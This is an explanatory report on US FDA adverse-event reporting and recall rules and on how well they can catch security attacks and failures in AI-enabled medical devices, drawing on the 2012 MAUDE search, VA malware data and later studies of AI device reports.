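# Can postmarket surveillance detect adversarial and security failures of AI?

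## How device reporting and recalls work, and what they were built to catch

Postmarket surveillance means collecting and acting on safety information about a product after it goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, which range from surgical masks to pacemakers. The category covers over 248,400 types of product, according to FDA's *Postmarket Device Safety-Related Communications*, a report to Congress on 2023 and 2024. A growing number of devices use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that FDA had authorised 950 of these by August 2024. The total has since passed a thousand.

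Regulators monitor devices after sale because premarket review can't settle every question about them, partly because surgeons need practice with a new device and a patient may carry an implant for life. *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Tan and colleagues, 2013) compared the American system with those of the European Union, Japan and China, and found that all four rely mainly on passive collection, in which the regulator waits for others to report trouble. In the United States, two sets of rules cover most of this reporting. One requires companies and hospitals to report adverse events, and the other requires companies to report the repairs and withdrawals that most people call recalls. Both were developed when the likely cause of trouble was a bad part or a bad batch. It is less clear how they apply to a sabotaged device or a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

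### From the bedside to FDA

Suppose an infusion pump delivers far too much of a drug into a patient's vein, and the patient stops breathing and needs resuscitation. Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), governs what the hospital must do next.

The hospital's reporting period starts when its medical staff have information that "reasonably suggests" the pump may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage to the body or its functions, or needs treatment to prevent such damage. The hospital reports a death to both FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, which then informs FDA, or directly to FDA if it cannot identify the manufacturer.

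| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other user facility | To FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer (to FDA if the maker is unknown) | No duty | 10 working days |
| Importer | To FDA and the manufacturer | To FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | To FDA | To FDA | To FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |

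Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same reporting duty as hospitals, but physicians' offices do not. Distributors must keep records of incidents but do not have to submit them, according to FDA's *eMDR* page for industry. Individual clinicians are not required to report either, and Kramer and colleagues note that they rarely do.

The third trigger, malfunction, applies even when no patient is injured. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise fails to perform as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction if a repeat, in the same device or a similar one, would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to play a part in such harm. A pump that over-delivers saline into a beaker during a maintenance check could therefore lead to a report. But the duty covers only manufacturers and importers, so a hospital technician who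 finds the fault can lawfully fix the pump without reporting it to anyone.

The five-day deadline applies when an event requires action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health", or when FDA has asked for five-day reports in writing.

Manufacturers do not have to be sure that a device was responsible before they report an event. Their current duty, set out in the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (the eCFR is the government's continually updated online edition of the regulations), covers information "from any source", which would include a lawsuit or a journal article as well as a hospital's letter. A report is not an admission of fault. The manufacturer must also seek missing details, investigate each event and evaluate its cause. However, a company need not report if its information would lead a person qualified to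 make a medical judgment to reasonably conclude that the device was not responsible. The regulation gives physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as examples of such people. The company must keep the reasoning on file.

Each report describes the event in codes. Under FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*, a manufacturer picks at least one code from each of seven types: the device problem, the component involved, the kind of investigation, its findings, its conclusion, the patient's symptoms and the effect on the patient's health. Hospitals and importers use only four types, leaving out the three about the investigation. A manufacturer still investigating can file a "pending" code and correct it later.

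These codes matter because people rely on them to sort a very large number of reports. openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists the hundred most common device problems in reports that FDA received between 29 April and 27 August 2026. The most common, "Failure to Osseointegrate" (an implant did not bond with bone), appears in 172,790 reports. Wireless communication problems account for 52,109 and computer software problems for 11,850. None of the hundred terms describes a security problem. This is weak evidence about how often attacks happen, because a security term could fall below the list's cut-off of about 2,100 reports, and a reporter could easily file an attack as a software problem.

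Most reports come from manufacturers, according to Kramer and colleagues, so the system depends on what manufacturers send. In *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (November 2026), the journalist Kenner described a study whose researchers accused FDA of accepting incomplete and late information from some companies. They estimated the resulting undercount at 12,000 or more adverse events. Reports on AI-enabled devices have more blank fields than reports on other devices, according to Babic and colleagues.

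FDA staff read the reports alongside inspection findings, complaints, laboratory tests, published research and other sources. The agency can ask for or require a device's removal from the market, inspect the factory, order a new study, move the device into a stricter regulatory class or warn the public. Sometimes it decides to take no action. It told Congress that it issued 51 safety communications on devices in 2023 and 2024, of which 32 gave new information about a device's safety. A single report can matter, but FDA says it hopes to find "patterns or clusters of adverse events" that point to a previously unknown risk, and an attack on a single patient would not produce a cluster.

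### Corrections, removals and recalls

A different set of rules, Part 806, applies when a company decides to fix its pumps. The eCFR's *General Provisions* define a correction as the repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling, destruction or inspection of a device without moving it from where it is used. A removal means taking the device somewhere else to do any of those things. A software update that a technician installs on the ward is a correction because it modifies the device in place.

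The company must report a correction or removal to FDA within ten working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk. The eCFR's *Reports and Records* lists what the report must include, such as the events behind the action, any injuries, the number of devices and everyone who received them. The company does not have to report routine servicing, improvements that do not reduce a risk to health, or fixes to stock that never left its control. Some security fixes also need no report if they meet separate FDA conditions. For any correction or removal it does not report, the company must record why, and FDA staff can ask to see the record.

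FDA calls a correction or removal a recall when the device breaks the law or endangers health. Manufacturers carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily. FDA can order one where a company fails to act on a device that is a risk to health, which it describes as rare. The agency sorts recalls into three classes by danger:

- Class I: a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm to health or death.
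- Class II: the device may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the device is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

When FDA wrote Part 806 in 1997, it deliberately defined "risk to health" to match recall classes I and II. A company that fixes a class III problem, such as a minor labelling violation, therefore usually has to keep a record of the fix but doesn't have to report it.

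Unlike Part 803, Part 806 can require a report when no event has occurred, which makes it important for security. A company that finds a dangerous weakness in a device through its own laboratory testing and patches it must tell FDA, even if every device in the field has worked perfectly. But the duty to report begins only when the company decides to act. A company that knows of the weakness and leaves it alone has made no correction, so it has nothing to report under Part 806.

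### What the authors of the rules had in mind

Congress first gave FDA broad powers over devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The best-known scandal behind that law was the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that caused serious infections in many of its users. FDA issued its first reporting rule on 14 September 1984, and from that December the rule required manufacturers and importers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to the preamble to FDA's 2014 rule on electronic reporting.

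The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended reporting to hospitals and other user facilities, where people see devices fail. It also filled a gap in the reporting of recalls. Before the act, according to the trade magazine MD+DI, companies had no general obligation to tell FDA when they recalled a product or helped customers correct one. In 1990 Congress was also investigating the Björk–Shiley artificial heart valve, which could fracture inside the patient. FDA published the core of the present reporting regulation, Part 803, on 11 December 1995 and the rule on corrections and removals on 19 May 1997. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005) rewrote Part 803 in plain language, as questions and answers.

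Device reporting and recalls were designed mostly to catch physical failures. Babic and colleagues describe an infrastructure that FDA first developed for hardware such as stents and hip implants and later extended to software. The contents of a Part 806 report reflect that origin. They include lot or serial numbers, manufacture and expiry dates, batch size, and each recipient's address. A regulator needs these details to track down a contaminated batch, but they are less helpful when every unit sold runs the same flawed code. No item specifically covers whether anyone has exploited the problem, although a company could mention it in its description of events.

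### The move from MAUDE to AEMS

FDA has long published device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which is awkward to search. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) note in *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* that a search reaches back only ten years, returns at most 500 records, and covers only a fraction of the fields users can see in a report.

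On 11 March 2026 FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to hold reports on all the products it regulates. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, at a cost of roughly $37 million. AEMS is an enlarged version of the old drug database under a new name. FDA said it would add device reports by the end of May.

They did not move on that schedule. FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* gives 27 July 2026 as the date for switching over the live system that receives device reports, after trial runs in May and June and a five-day outage. It is less clear whether MAUDE has closed. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published by a subscription news service on 18 August, still drew its device reports from MAUDE and described the database as updated monthly. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running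 list of announcements from the agency's device centre, has no notice of MAUDE's retirement between early August and 25 November, and an earlier edition has none going back to 28 May. Both editions leave some dates blank, so the lack of a notice is suggestive at best. FDA probably moved the receiving system in July and kept the old public database running for at least a while afterwards.

Reporting duties stayed the same throughout, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' client advisory *Adverse Events Centralized*. FDA also kept the electronic format and address for submissions, but the coding changed. The new system rejects the two-letter country codes in the international standard ISO 3166-1, and companies with their own reporting software have until 31 March 2027 to adopt revised event codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators.

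The larger change should be in access. FDA promises to publish reports in real time. Morgan Lewis expects AEMS to offer device records back to 1986 and built-in charts, though it infers this from what the system already offers for drugs. FDA also plans to use the platform for consumer complaints, allegations of misconduct and whistleblower submissions, some of which could concern security. These changes may help an outside analyst spot a cluster of reports sooner, but they can't add a cause that the original reporter never suspected.

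### Does an attack count?

Part 803 defines when a device has "caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The definition lists failure, malfunction, improper or inadequate design, manufacture, labelling and user error as causes, but not the actions of an attacker.

The list can be read as a fair description of the system's purpose, which is to find defects and leave attacks to others. Both history and practice support this reading. People investigating a bad outcome tend to look for the causes they know. The regulation's examples of people qualified to rule out a device as the cause include no security specialist, and the search for clusters suits faults that recur across many patients.

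The regulation's wording suggests that harm caused by an attack is also reportable. The six causes follow the word "including", which normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. The main clause covers any death or serious injury in which a device "was or may have been a factor". The outcome triggers the duty to report, so the overdosed patient counts whether the pump's motor stuck, a nurse mistyped the dose or an intruder changed it. The pump the intruder tampered with also fits the definition of a malfunction, because it did not perform as intended. The list includes user error too, so the regulation already covers harm that starts with a person rather than a product fault.

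The outcome reading looks much stronger legally. An injury from an attack is reportable, and a company that didn't report one because a criminal was to blame would be taking a serious risk. But the defect reading is still a good guide to what the system will detect, because someone at the hospital must first suspect the pump rather than the patient's illness, and someone at the manufacturer must then look for tampering. The regulation requires the company to investigate the cause but lets it choose the method.

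Outcomes also cannot reveal a security flaw that has not yet caused harm. A pump with a guessable password may work as designed and have hurt nobody. It could be argued that the pump has malfunctioned anyway, because its performance specifications include every claim in the labelling. If the labelling includes a claim that only authorised staff can change the dose, showing that someone else can change it would show that the pump does not meet its specifications. Even then, a report is due only if the malfunction would be "likely" to cause serious harm if it recurred. Engineers can estimate that likelihood for a worn valve, but it is much harder to estimate when the harm depends on whether someone decides to attack.

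### Defects, vulnerabilities and four test events

A defect is a fault in design, manufacture or labelling that causes failure without anyone intending it. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. An adversarial failure is one that someone causes deliberately, for example by altering an AI model's inputs, its training data or the software around it. The categories overlap, since many vulnerabilities begin as design defects. Worn parts fail sporadically, at a rate that past failures help to predict, but an attacker could use a vulnerability that has been harmless for years to disable every connected unit within hours.

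Four events, each with a simple example, show where the reporting rules apply and where they give out.

The most straightforward case is an attack that injures a patient. For example, an attacker on the hospital's network raises the dose on an infusion pump, and the patient needs resuscitation. If someone connects the injury with the pump, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer and the manufacturer must report it to FDA, even if neither knows there was an attack.

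When an attack is found before anyone is hurt, whether FDA learns of it depends largely on who finds it. Suppose a hospital technician discovers that someone has replaced the software on a ventilator in the storeroom. No patient has been harmed, so the hospital has no duty to report. If the technician calls the manufacturer, it must decide whether the ventilator malfunctioned and whether a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. For a ventilator the answer is probably yes, which would require the manufacturer to report to FDA. But the technician doesn't have to call, and FDA's learning of the attack depends on that call.

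An unexploited vulnerability is one that no one has used to attack a real device. For example, a researcher may show in a laboratory that a certain pacemaker will accept commands from any nearby radio. Part 803 barely applies, because no patient's pacemaker has malfunctioned. Part 806 applies once the manufacturer issues a fix to reduce the risk to health, and until then FDA may not learn of the vulnerability through either route.

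The last case is an attack that nobody recognises. Someone slightly alters a patient's CT scan before an AI program reads it, and the program misses a tumour. A year later another doctor finds the cancer and assumes the earlier result was an ordinary missed diagnosis. The hospital might report the program for a wrong reading, but the report to FDA would then give the wrong cause. More probably, nobody reports anything. The duty to report begins only when someone has information that reasonably suggests the device played a part, so if no one has that information, staying silent breaks no rule.

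## The 2012 search for security problems in FDA databases

FDA publishes its recalls and device reports, so outsiders can check them for attacks and security flaws. Physicians in Boston and computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst were apparently the first to try. In *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012) searched three public sources, one of them going back almost twelve years, and found one event with a real link to security or privacy.

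### Three sources and three kinds of search

To learn what kinds of devices companies recall, the team first read FDA's weekly enforcement reports from January 2009 to May 2011, which list the agency's regulatory actions. They found 1,845 device recalls. Of the recalled devices, 605 included computers, 35 stored patient data and 31 could communicate wirelessly (a table in the paper swaps the last two figures). Mechanical problems accounted for half of the recalls and software for 15%.

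One of these recalls was for an infusion pump control unit whose screen could freeze under certain wireless network conditions and delay treatment. The notice describes this as a communication error. Deliberate interference with the network might cause the same error, and a reader could not tell from the notice whether the cause was deliberate.

Next the team searched FDA's recall database, which goes back to November 2002, for the words "security" and "privacy". The only result was for "security", a class II recall of a radiotherapy system with a panel for changing the machine's calibration settings. Only certain privileged users and field engineers were supposed to have access to that panel, and the incomplete record suggests that this restriction may have failed. The team seems to have left this recall out of its total, since it wrote that the recall database yielded nothing related to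 security or privacy. That exclusion is debatable, because a lapse in access control on a machine that delivers radiation looks like a security problem. Including the recall would raise the total from one to two.

The third search covered MAUDE from January 2000 to November 2011. The team picked out the three terms whose names suggested security or privacy from a menu of nearly 1,000 product-problem terms, and read every report filed under them. They did not search the written descriptions of events.

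| Term in MAUDE | Reports | What the reports described |
|---|---|---|
| Computer system security problem | 4 | Two hip implants and a knee implant that had worn or loosened; a powered wheelchair, with no description |
| Patient data issue | 5 | A heart patient's data reaching the wrong practice; a mismatch between a heart device's data and the medical record; blood samples matched to the wrong names; a stent that seemed to lack its cover; one report with no description |
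| Unauthorized access to computer system | 0 | None |

The authors judged only one report relevant, the first under "patient data issue". A remote monitoring system kept sending a heart patient's data to a practice that no longer treated the patient. This was a privacy lapse with no attacker and no injury. The authors do not explain how they judged the reports, but they reprint all nine, and their decisions are easy to accept.

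None of the four reports filed under the computer security term described a security problem, so counting the term would have produced four false positives over twelve years. One report was about a worn hip liner. It is unclear why someone filed it under computer security, but an obvious guess is that they selected the wrong term from a menu of a thousand.

### A report filed as a test

On 19 July 2011, one of the authors also reported a software vulnerability in an automated external defibrillator, the kind of device that airports and offices keep for treating cardiac arrest, through MedWatch, FDA's programme for voluntary reports. In *Take Two Software Updates and See Me in the Morning*, Hanna, Rolles and colleagues had found that one defibrillator model would accept counterfeit software updates, and the report almost certainly concerned that model. Two researchers worked on both papers.

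On 19 January 2012 the report was still missing from MAUDE. The team found it there in April.

The sender of a planted report like this one knows exactly what went in and when, so its appearance in the database shows that this sort of report can get through and roughly how long it took. A search of existing records can't show this. The result was partly encouraging, since an unexploited vulnerability entered MAUDE although no rule required anyone to report it. But Kramer and colleagues wrote that the report took nine months to appear, while attackers often exploit an ordinary computer flaw around the world within hours of its discovery.

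However, one trial supports only modest conclusions. The report appeared between January and April, so the true delay could have been little more than six months. This report may also have taken unusually long to appear. A single voluntary report is weak evidence of how quickly FDA handles manufacturers' mandatory reports, and its publication date doesn't show when FDA staff first read it. Hanna and colleagues say they also notified FDA and the manufacturer of their findings, so the report was not the agency's only source of information.

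The trial also did not test whether hospital staff would recognise an attack, which is probably the hardest step. The sender was part of a team with security expertise and already knew that the defibrillator had a flaw, which a nurse whose defibrillator fails to deliver a shock would not know. Estimating how often hospitals recognise an attack would require a different experiment that stages faults on real wards.

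### Few attacks, or attacks that nobody saw?

The authors considered two explanations for their near-empty result. There may have been few security problems to find, which would be somewhat reassuring, or the problems may have occurred but the system failed to record them in a recognisable form. They thought the second explanation more likely.

Finding no attacks in MAUDE is weak evidence that none occurred. For the 2012 search to find an attack, someone had to notice that a device had gone wrong, suspect tampering, send a report and choose a security term. If each step had a 50% chance of happening, a hundred attacks would produce about six reports under a security term. A 50% chance of suspecting tampering seems high for a busy ward.

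The best evidence that events went missing comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large network of public hospitals for US military veterans. Its security office kept its own count of malware on medical devices, and between January 2009 and December 2011 it detected 142 infections affecting 207 devices across 156 medical centres, in departments from radiology to the sleep laboratory. Devices often became unavailable for care as a result. In one extreme case, an infection in a cardiac catheterisation laboratory forced staff to move patients to another hospital. None of the reports that the team found under MAUDE's security and privacy terms describes a similar event.

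Infections were also a problem at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where Kramer worked. *Regulatory Responsibilities for Medical Device Security* (Fu, 2012), a set of slides for a regulatory conference, reports that the center had 664 medical devices running versions of Windows. Clinical systems without antivirus software lasted 12 days on average before becoming infected, while those with antivirus software and security patches lasted more than 300. Fu also co-authored the 2012 search and the defibrillator study, so much of the early evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

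The VA figures show that malicious software was common on hospital devices and that anyone relying on FDA's security terms would have missed it. They don't show that hospitals broke the reporting rules. Many of the 142 infections were probably malfunctions that hurt nobody, which hospitals don't have to report, so staff could have recognised an infection, cleaned the device and lawfully not reported it to FDA. The team also didn't try to match each VA incident to a report in MAUDE, and some may be recorded there as crashes or frozen screens.

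Kramer and colleagues suggest several reasons why people didn't report problems, including a lack of time, incentives and convenient ways to report. They also doubt that clinicians without security training can tell a virus from a slow computer.

The reassuring explanation, that few problems occurred, is stronger for attacks aimed at a particular device. All the malicious software that the VA detected was conventional, and none was written for medical equipment. The most common kind recruited the machines into botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals rent out for sending spam and for other attacks. The VA was looking for infections and found many, but it found no sign of anyone trying to alter treatment. This is evidence that such attacks were rare, although a search for malicious software could easily miss someone who logged in with a stolen password and changed a setting.

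In the same records, the team examined 523 recalls from 2002 to 2010 in which software was the stated reason. Of these notices, 428 mentioned an upgrade, but only 258 described how to install it. One common source of infection at the VA was the USB drives that manufacturers' own representatives plugged in to update devices, so a recall meant to fix a software fault could also spread malware.

FDA's official position still resembles the 2012 result. Its *Cybersecurity* page lists 18 alerts and safety communications issued between June 2013 and January 2025. In each case, the agency knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident, and of nobody deliberately targeting a specific device in clinical use. *RunSafe Security Releases 2026 Medical Device Cybersecurity Index* (Cox, 2026) gives a different impression. It describes a survey of 551 healthcare professionals in the United States,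 Britain and Germany, in which 24% of organisations reported cyberattacks or exploited vulnerabilities involving medical devices. RunSafe is a security company with an interest in a high figure, but the two accounts are compatible, because an attack can take a device out of use for a day without causing an injury that anyone traces back to it.

### Searches since 2012

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2012 study. The closest attempt is *Maude Miner* (Lovett, Foo Kune and Fu, 2013), in which Fu's own group built a tool to search the reports' written descriptions, which the 2012 study had not searched. They did not trust the codes because the clinicians who fill in reports have no security training and rarely, if ever, choose a security term.

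Searching the text for security terms was difficult because the words usually mean something else in medical reports. "Virus" usually refers to an infection in the patient, "worm" can refer to a clamp, and "Trojan" refers to a condom. The group had more success searching for symptoms. A search for "blue screen" together with "crash" led them to 50 reports about a device running Windows NT 4.0, an old operating system with known flaws that Microsoft could not fix. The group could not tell from the reports whether anyone had exploited those flaws, and said that only further analysis of the devices could settle it.

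Later researchers have mostly looked for security problems outside FDA's records. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, describe a research programme that used recalls and MAUDE to study computer failures, but public vulnerability databases to study security flaws. From one government source, they extracted 140 records from 1999 to 2018 that may have concerned medical devices. Working attacks were publicly available for 18 of the vulnerabilities. Fernández-Alemán, Carrillo-de-Gea and García-Berná (2023) also based their study of health-system vulnerabilities on the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software flaws.

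Using vulnerability records makes sense for finding weaknesses, because the people who file them know what they are describing. But the records cover flaws in products, not what happened to patients, so they can't replace the search that Kramer's team attempted.

### The codes today

FDA still has a code for security problems, number 2899, "Computer System Security Problem". CISMeF's *Computer System Security Problem*, an entry in a terminology catalogue at Rouen University Hospital in France, gives its definition. The code covers unauthorised access to a software system, or unauthorised modification of it, "resulting in a loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the program, its data or the whole device. These are the standard categories of harm in computer security. An infected scanner fits the definition well, as does a pump whose settings an intruder has changed. A flaw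 that nobody has used is a poor fit, because it has involved no unauthorised access or loss.

*Lovett and colleagues* counted two more security codes among the 986 in use in 2013: 2882 for application security and 3025 for unauthorised access to a computer system.

FDA's numbers also correspond to codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where those beginning with A describe the problem with the device. A11 covers all software problems and is divided into more specific terms. Researchers who use only the top-level codes cannot separate security reports from reports of ordinary bugs. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), for example, sorts reports into only the 27 top-level categories.

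A search by device problem, like the one in 2012, could also miss an attack that the manufacturer had investigated and confirmed. In a guide published in February, IMDRF (2026) advises reporters to use A codes for the problem they observed and to choose terms that are "factual and not speculative". If a pump froze, a reporter would naturally choose a code for freezing. If the manufacturer later discovers tampering, there are separate codes for the investigation's findings and conclusion, but the problem codes should still reflect what people observed at the time. This advice is sensible for tracking faults, but it can leave the tampering out of the codes that such a search uses.

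The guide works through twenty examples, from a broken hip implant to an AI program that failed on a chest X-ray, and none of their titles mentions security. Reporters who can't find a suitable term may use A27, "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available", and those who need it repeatedly can request a new term. The forum revises its codes every year, so these requests can have an effect. Its March update (IMDRF, 2026) records 43 changes to the list of device problems.

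### Reporting a vulnerability now

A hospital engineer who finds a vulnerability today can do much the same as the co-author did in 2011. FDA asks health professionals to report cybersecurity issues on MedWatch Form 3500, and patients and carers to use Form 3500B. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must also follow the mandatory reporting rules when an event meets the criteria. FDA's instructions include no form for independent researchers.

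Phil Englert, writing in the hospital-technology magazine TechNation, encourages hospitals to use this route even when nobody has been hurt, partly to push manufacturers to issue patches faster. In his sample report, engineers doing a routine security check find that an imaginary infusion pump relies on an outdated method of remote access with no encryption. The report gives the model and date, classes the event as a malfunction, explains what an intruder could do and states that no patient has been harmed. It also says that the hospital has moved the pumps to a separate part of its network and told the manufacturer.

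Englert says that MAUDE has no cybersecurity tag, but he overlooks code 2899. His advice to include words such as "cybersecurity" and "vulnerability" in the description is still good, because it lets people find the report by searching the text. FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, so few people will come across an unlabelled one by chance. The long wait for publication may end if FDA keeps its promise to publish reports in AEMS in real time and applies it to voluntary reports.

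Researchers' findings have often reached FDA in another way. FDA warned about flaws in Hospira's infusion pumps in May 2015 and in St. Jude Medical's cardiac devices in January 2017. In both cases, the agency says it learned of the flaws after outside researchers had released information about them.

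## Adverse-event reports and recalls of AI-enabled devices

Searches of FDA's records may find few security problems partly because most device problems of any kind never reach those records. An attack on an AI program would have to be reported through the same hospitals, companies and forms as a cracked hip implant, so how well this system captures ordinary failures is relevant to attacks too.

Adverse events often go unreported. Some reports arrive late, in the wrong category or without the details needed to explain what happened. Others attribute an injury to a device that had little to do with it. No single correction can fix all these problems, because missing reports make the totals too low and mistaken attributions make them too high.

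### How much reaches the database

Rita Redberg, then editor of JAMA Internal Medicine, says in Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* that most adverse events never reach MAUDE. The shortfall is hard to measure because that requires counting events nobody reported. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, a study of Germany, quotes an estimate by Craig and colleagues that only about 0.5% of adverse device events in Australia are officially reported. German authorities recorded 184 deaths associated with devices from 2005 to 2015, or about 17 a year. If those were only 0.5% of the total, the true figure would exceed 3,000 a year. The study warns that this is probably too high, since people report deaths more readily than lesser events. Scaling up FDA's figures would raise the same problem, and there is no particular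 reason to think that the Australian rate holds for AI programs in American hospitals.

*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, gives several reasons why adverse events involving devices go unreported. Staff may not realise that a device was involved or know how to report the event, and many work in places where reporting is not customary. Staff are probably more likely to overlook the role of AI than that of most equipment, because a program that analyses scans in the background is less noticeable than a pump beside the bed.

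The few figures on software are consistent with under-reporting. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports under product codes for stand-alone medical software from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000 of the 5.1 million reports MAUDE received on all devices. The low figure doesn't prove under-reporting, since software can't crack or leak and the count leaves out programs built into hardware. But so few reports make patterns hard to find.

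Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined how often companies meet their 30-day reporting deadline. The study covered more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them late, and over two-thirds of the late reports came more than six months after the company learned of the event. Nearly 30% of reports were either late or lacked a valid date, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Headlines saying that a third of reports were late overstate the finding, because roughly 16% of reports lacked a valid date and may have been on time.

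Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. This suggests that a regulator could fix much of the problem by pressing a few companies to report on time. It also means that the delay for a particular AI device depends heavily on its manufacturer.

FDA also lets manufacturers of some devices report certain malfunctions in grouped summaries instead of individually, so a record in the database may represent one failure or many. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the cohort study from June 2026, found that 552 of 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for summary reporting. Summaries save effort on familiar faults, but they could hide an unusual one, because an employee decides which failures belong together before anyone outside the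 company sees them.

### Deaths in the wrong category

Reporters class each event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". Death is the only category in which FDA routinely reviews every report. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration* (2021) examined how many deaths were filed under the other categories. The researchers used a language-processing program to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient expired", then read samples by hand.

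The program picked out 290,141 reports, of which reporters had classed 151,145 as deaths. The team estimated that 23% of the rest, or about 31,552, also described a patient who had died. By that estimate, reporters had filed 17% of all the deaths in another category. The German study says that reporters misclassified nearly a quarter of deaths, apparently using the 23% figure instead of the 17%.

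Someone did report these deaths to FDA, but in a category where the agency might not read the reports, which is a different problem from under-reporting. A death in the description does not mean that the device was responsible. But the rules require a reporter to choose "death" when the cause of death is unknown, and an investigator looking for sabotage would want to see reports of unexplained deaths.

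### What 943 reports on AI-enabled devices contain

Babic and colleagues used the same database to link 823 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023 to 943 adverse-event reports from those years. About 91% of these reports described malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports on other devices.

Two products account for a large share of the reports. A mass spectrometer from bioMérieux that identifies microbes in patients' samples has 319. Most of these say that it named the wrong microbe, apparently because of gaps in its library of known profiles. Such a mistake could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong antibiotic, but it is hard to tell from the reports how serious the errors were. Dario's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app and sometimes gave incorrect readings, has 275. The paper avoids calling either product unsafe and suggests that their makers may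 just be diligent about reporting.

The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. Its table contradicts this. The four most-reported product types account for 776 of the 943 reports (82%), and four individual devices cannot have more reports than those four types. The reports are clearly concentrated, but the paper doesn't establish that they are more concentrated than reports on other devices.

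Another figure needs correcting. The text says that 73% of reports fail to show whether the reporter was a health professional. The counts beside it are 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", which come to 610, or 65%. With that change, the missing information looks like this:

| Missing field | AI-enabled devices | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
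| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations, though the most striking result, mostly reflect how people fill in MAUDE reports on any device. The missing dates and occupations are more informative about AI. Some of these gaps may be hard to fill. In one report, Dario wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another, the manufacturer had contacted the user several times without an answer.

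The date and place of an event matter more for detecting a security failure than for detecting a worn part. An investigator who knew that four scanners had failed in the same hospital on the same afternoon would have a reason to check the network. None of the 943 reports included a location, and almost a third had no date, so an investigator could not find such a cluster from the structured data.

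The written descriptions don't always make up for the blank fields. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports and found that 34.5% (about 148) lacked the information needed to say whether AI had contributed to the event. These events were reported, so the failure was in the quality of the reports.

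### When a report blames the device

Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death, and the device does not seem to have caused either one. In November 2018 a woman told Dario that her husband, who used its glucose monitor, had died. It later became clear that the monitor had nothing to do with his death. In February 2019 a man reported the death of his wife, who also used the monitor. She had many other health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved.

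Babic and colleagues also question an injury report on HeartFlow, a service that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. In January 2019, HeartFlow gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, a further scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues conclude that "injury" was the wrong category because the device did not cause the harm.

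That seems too strict, since Part 803 also covers injuries that start with user error. HeartFlow was probably right to report an injury, but a researcher would be wrong to count the report as a case of AI hurting a patient. The two deaths are better examples of over-attribution, since neither caller gave much reason to suspect the monitor.

Over-attribution is also hard to measure because the evidence for it usually comes from the manufacturer. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and told FDA that some came from "user confusion". The company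 may well be right, but it declined to explain every incident fully, and nobody else can check its conclusions from the public reports.

### Why the totals differ

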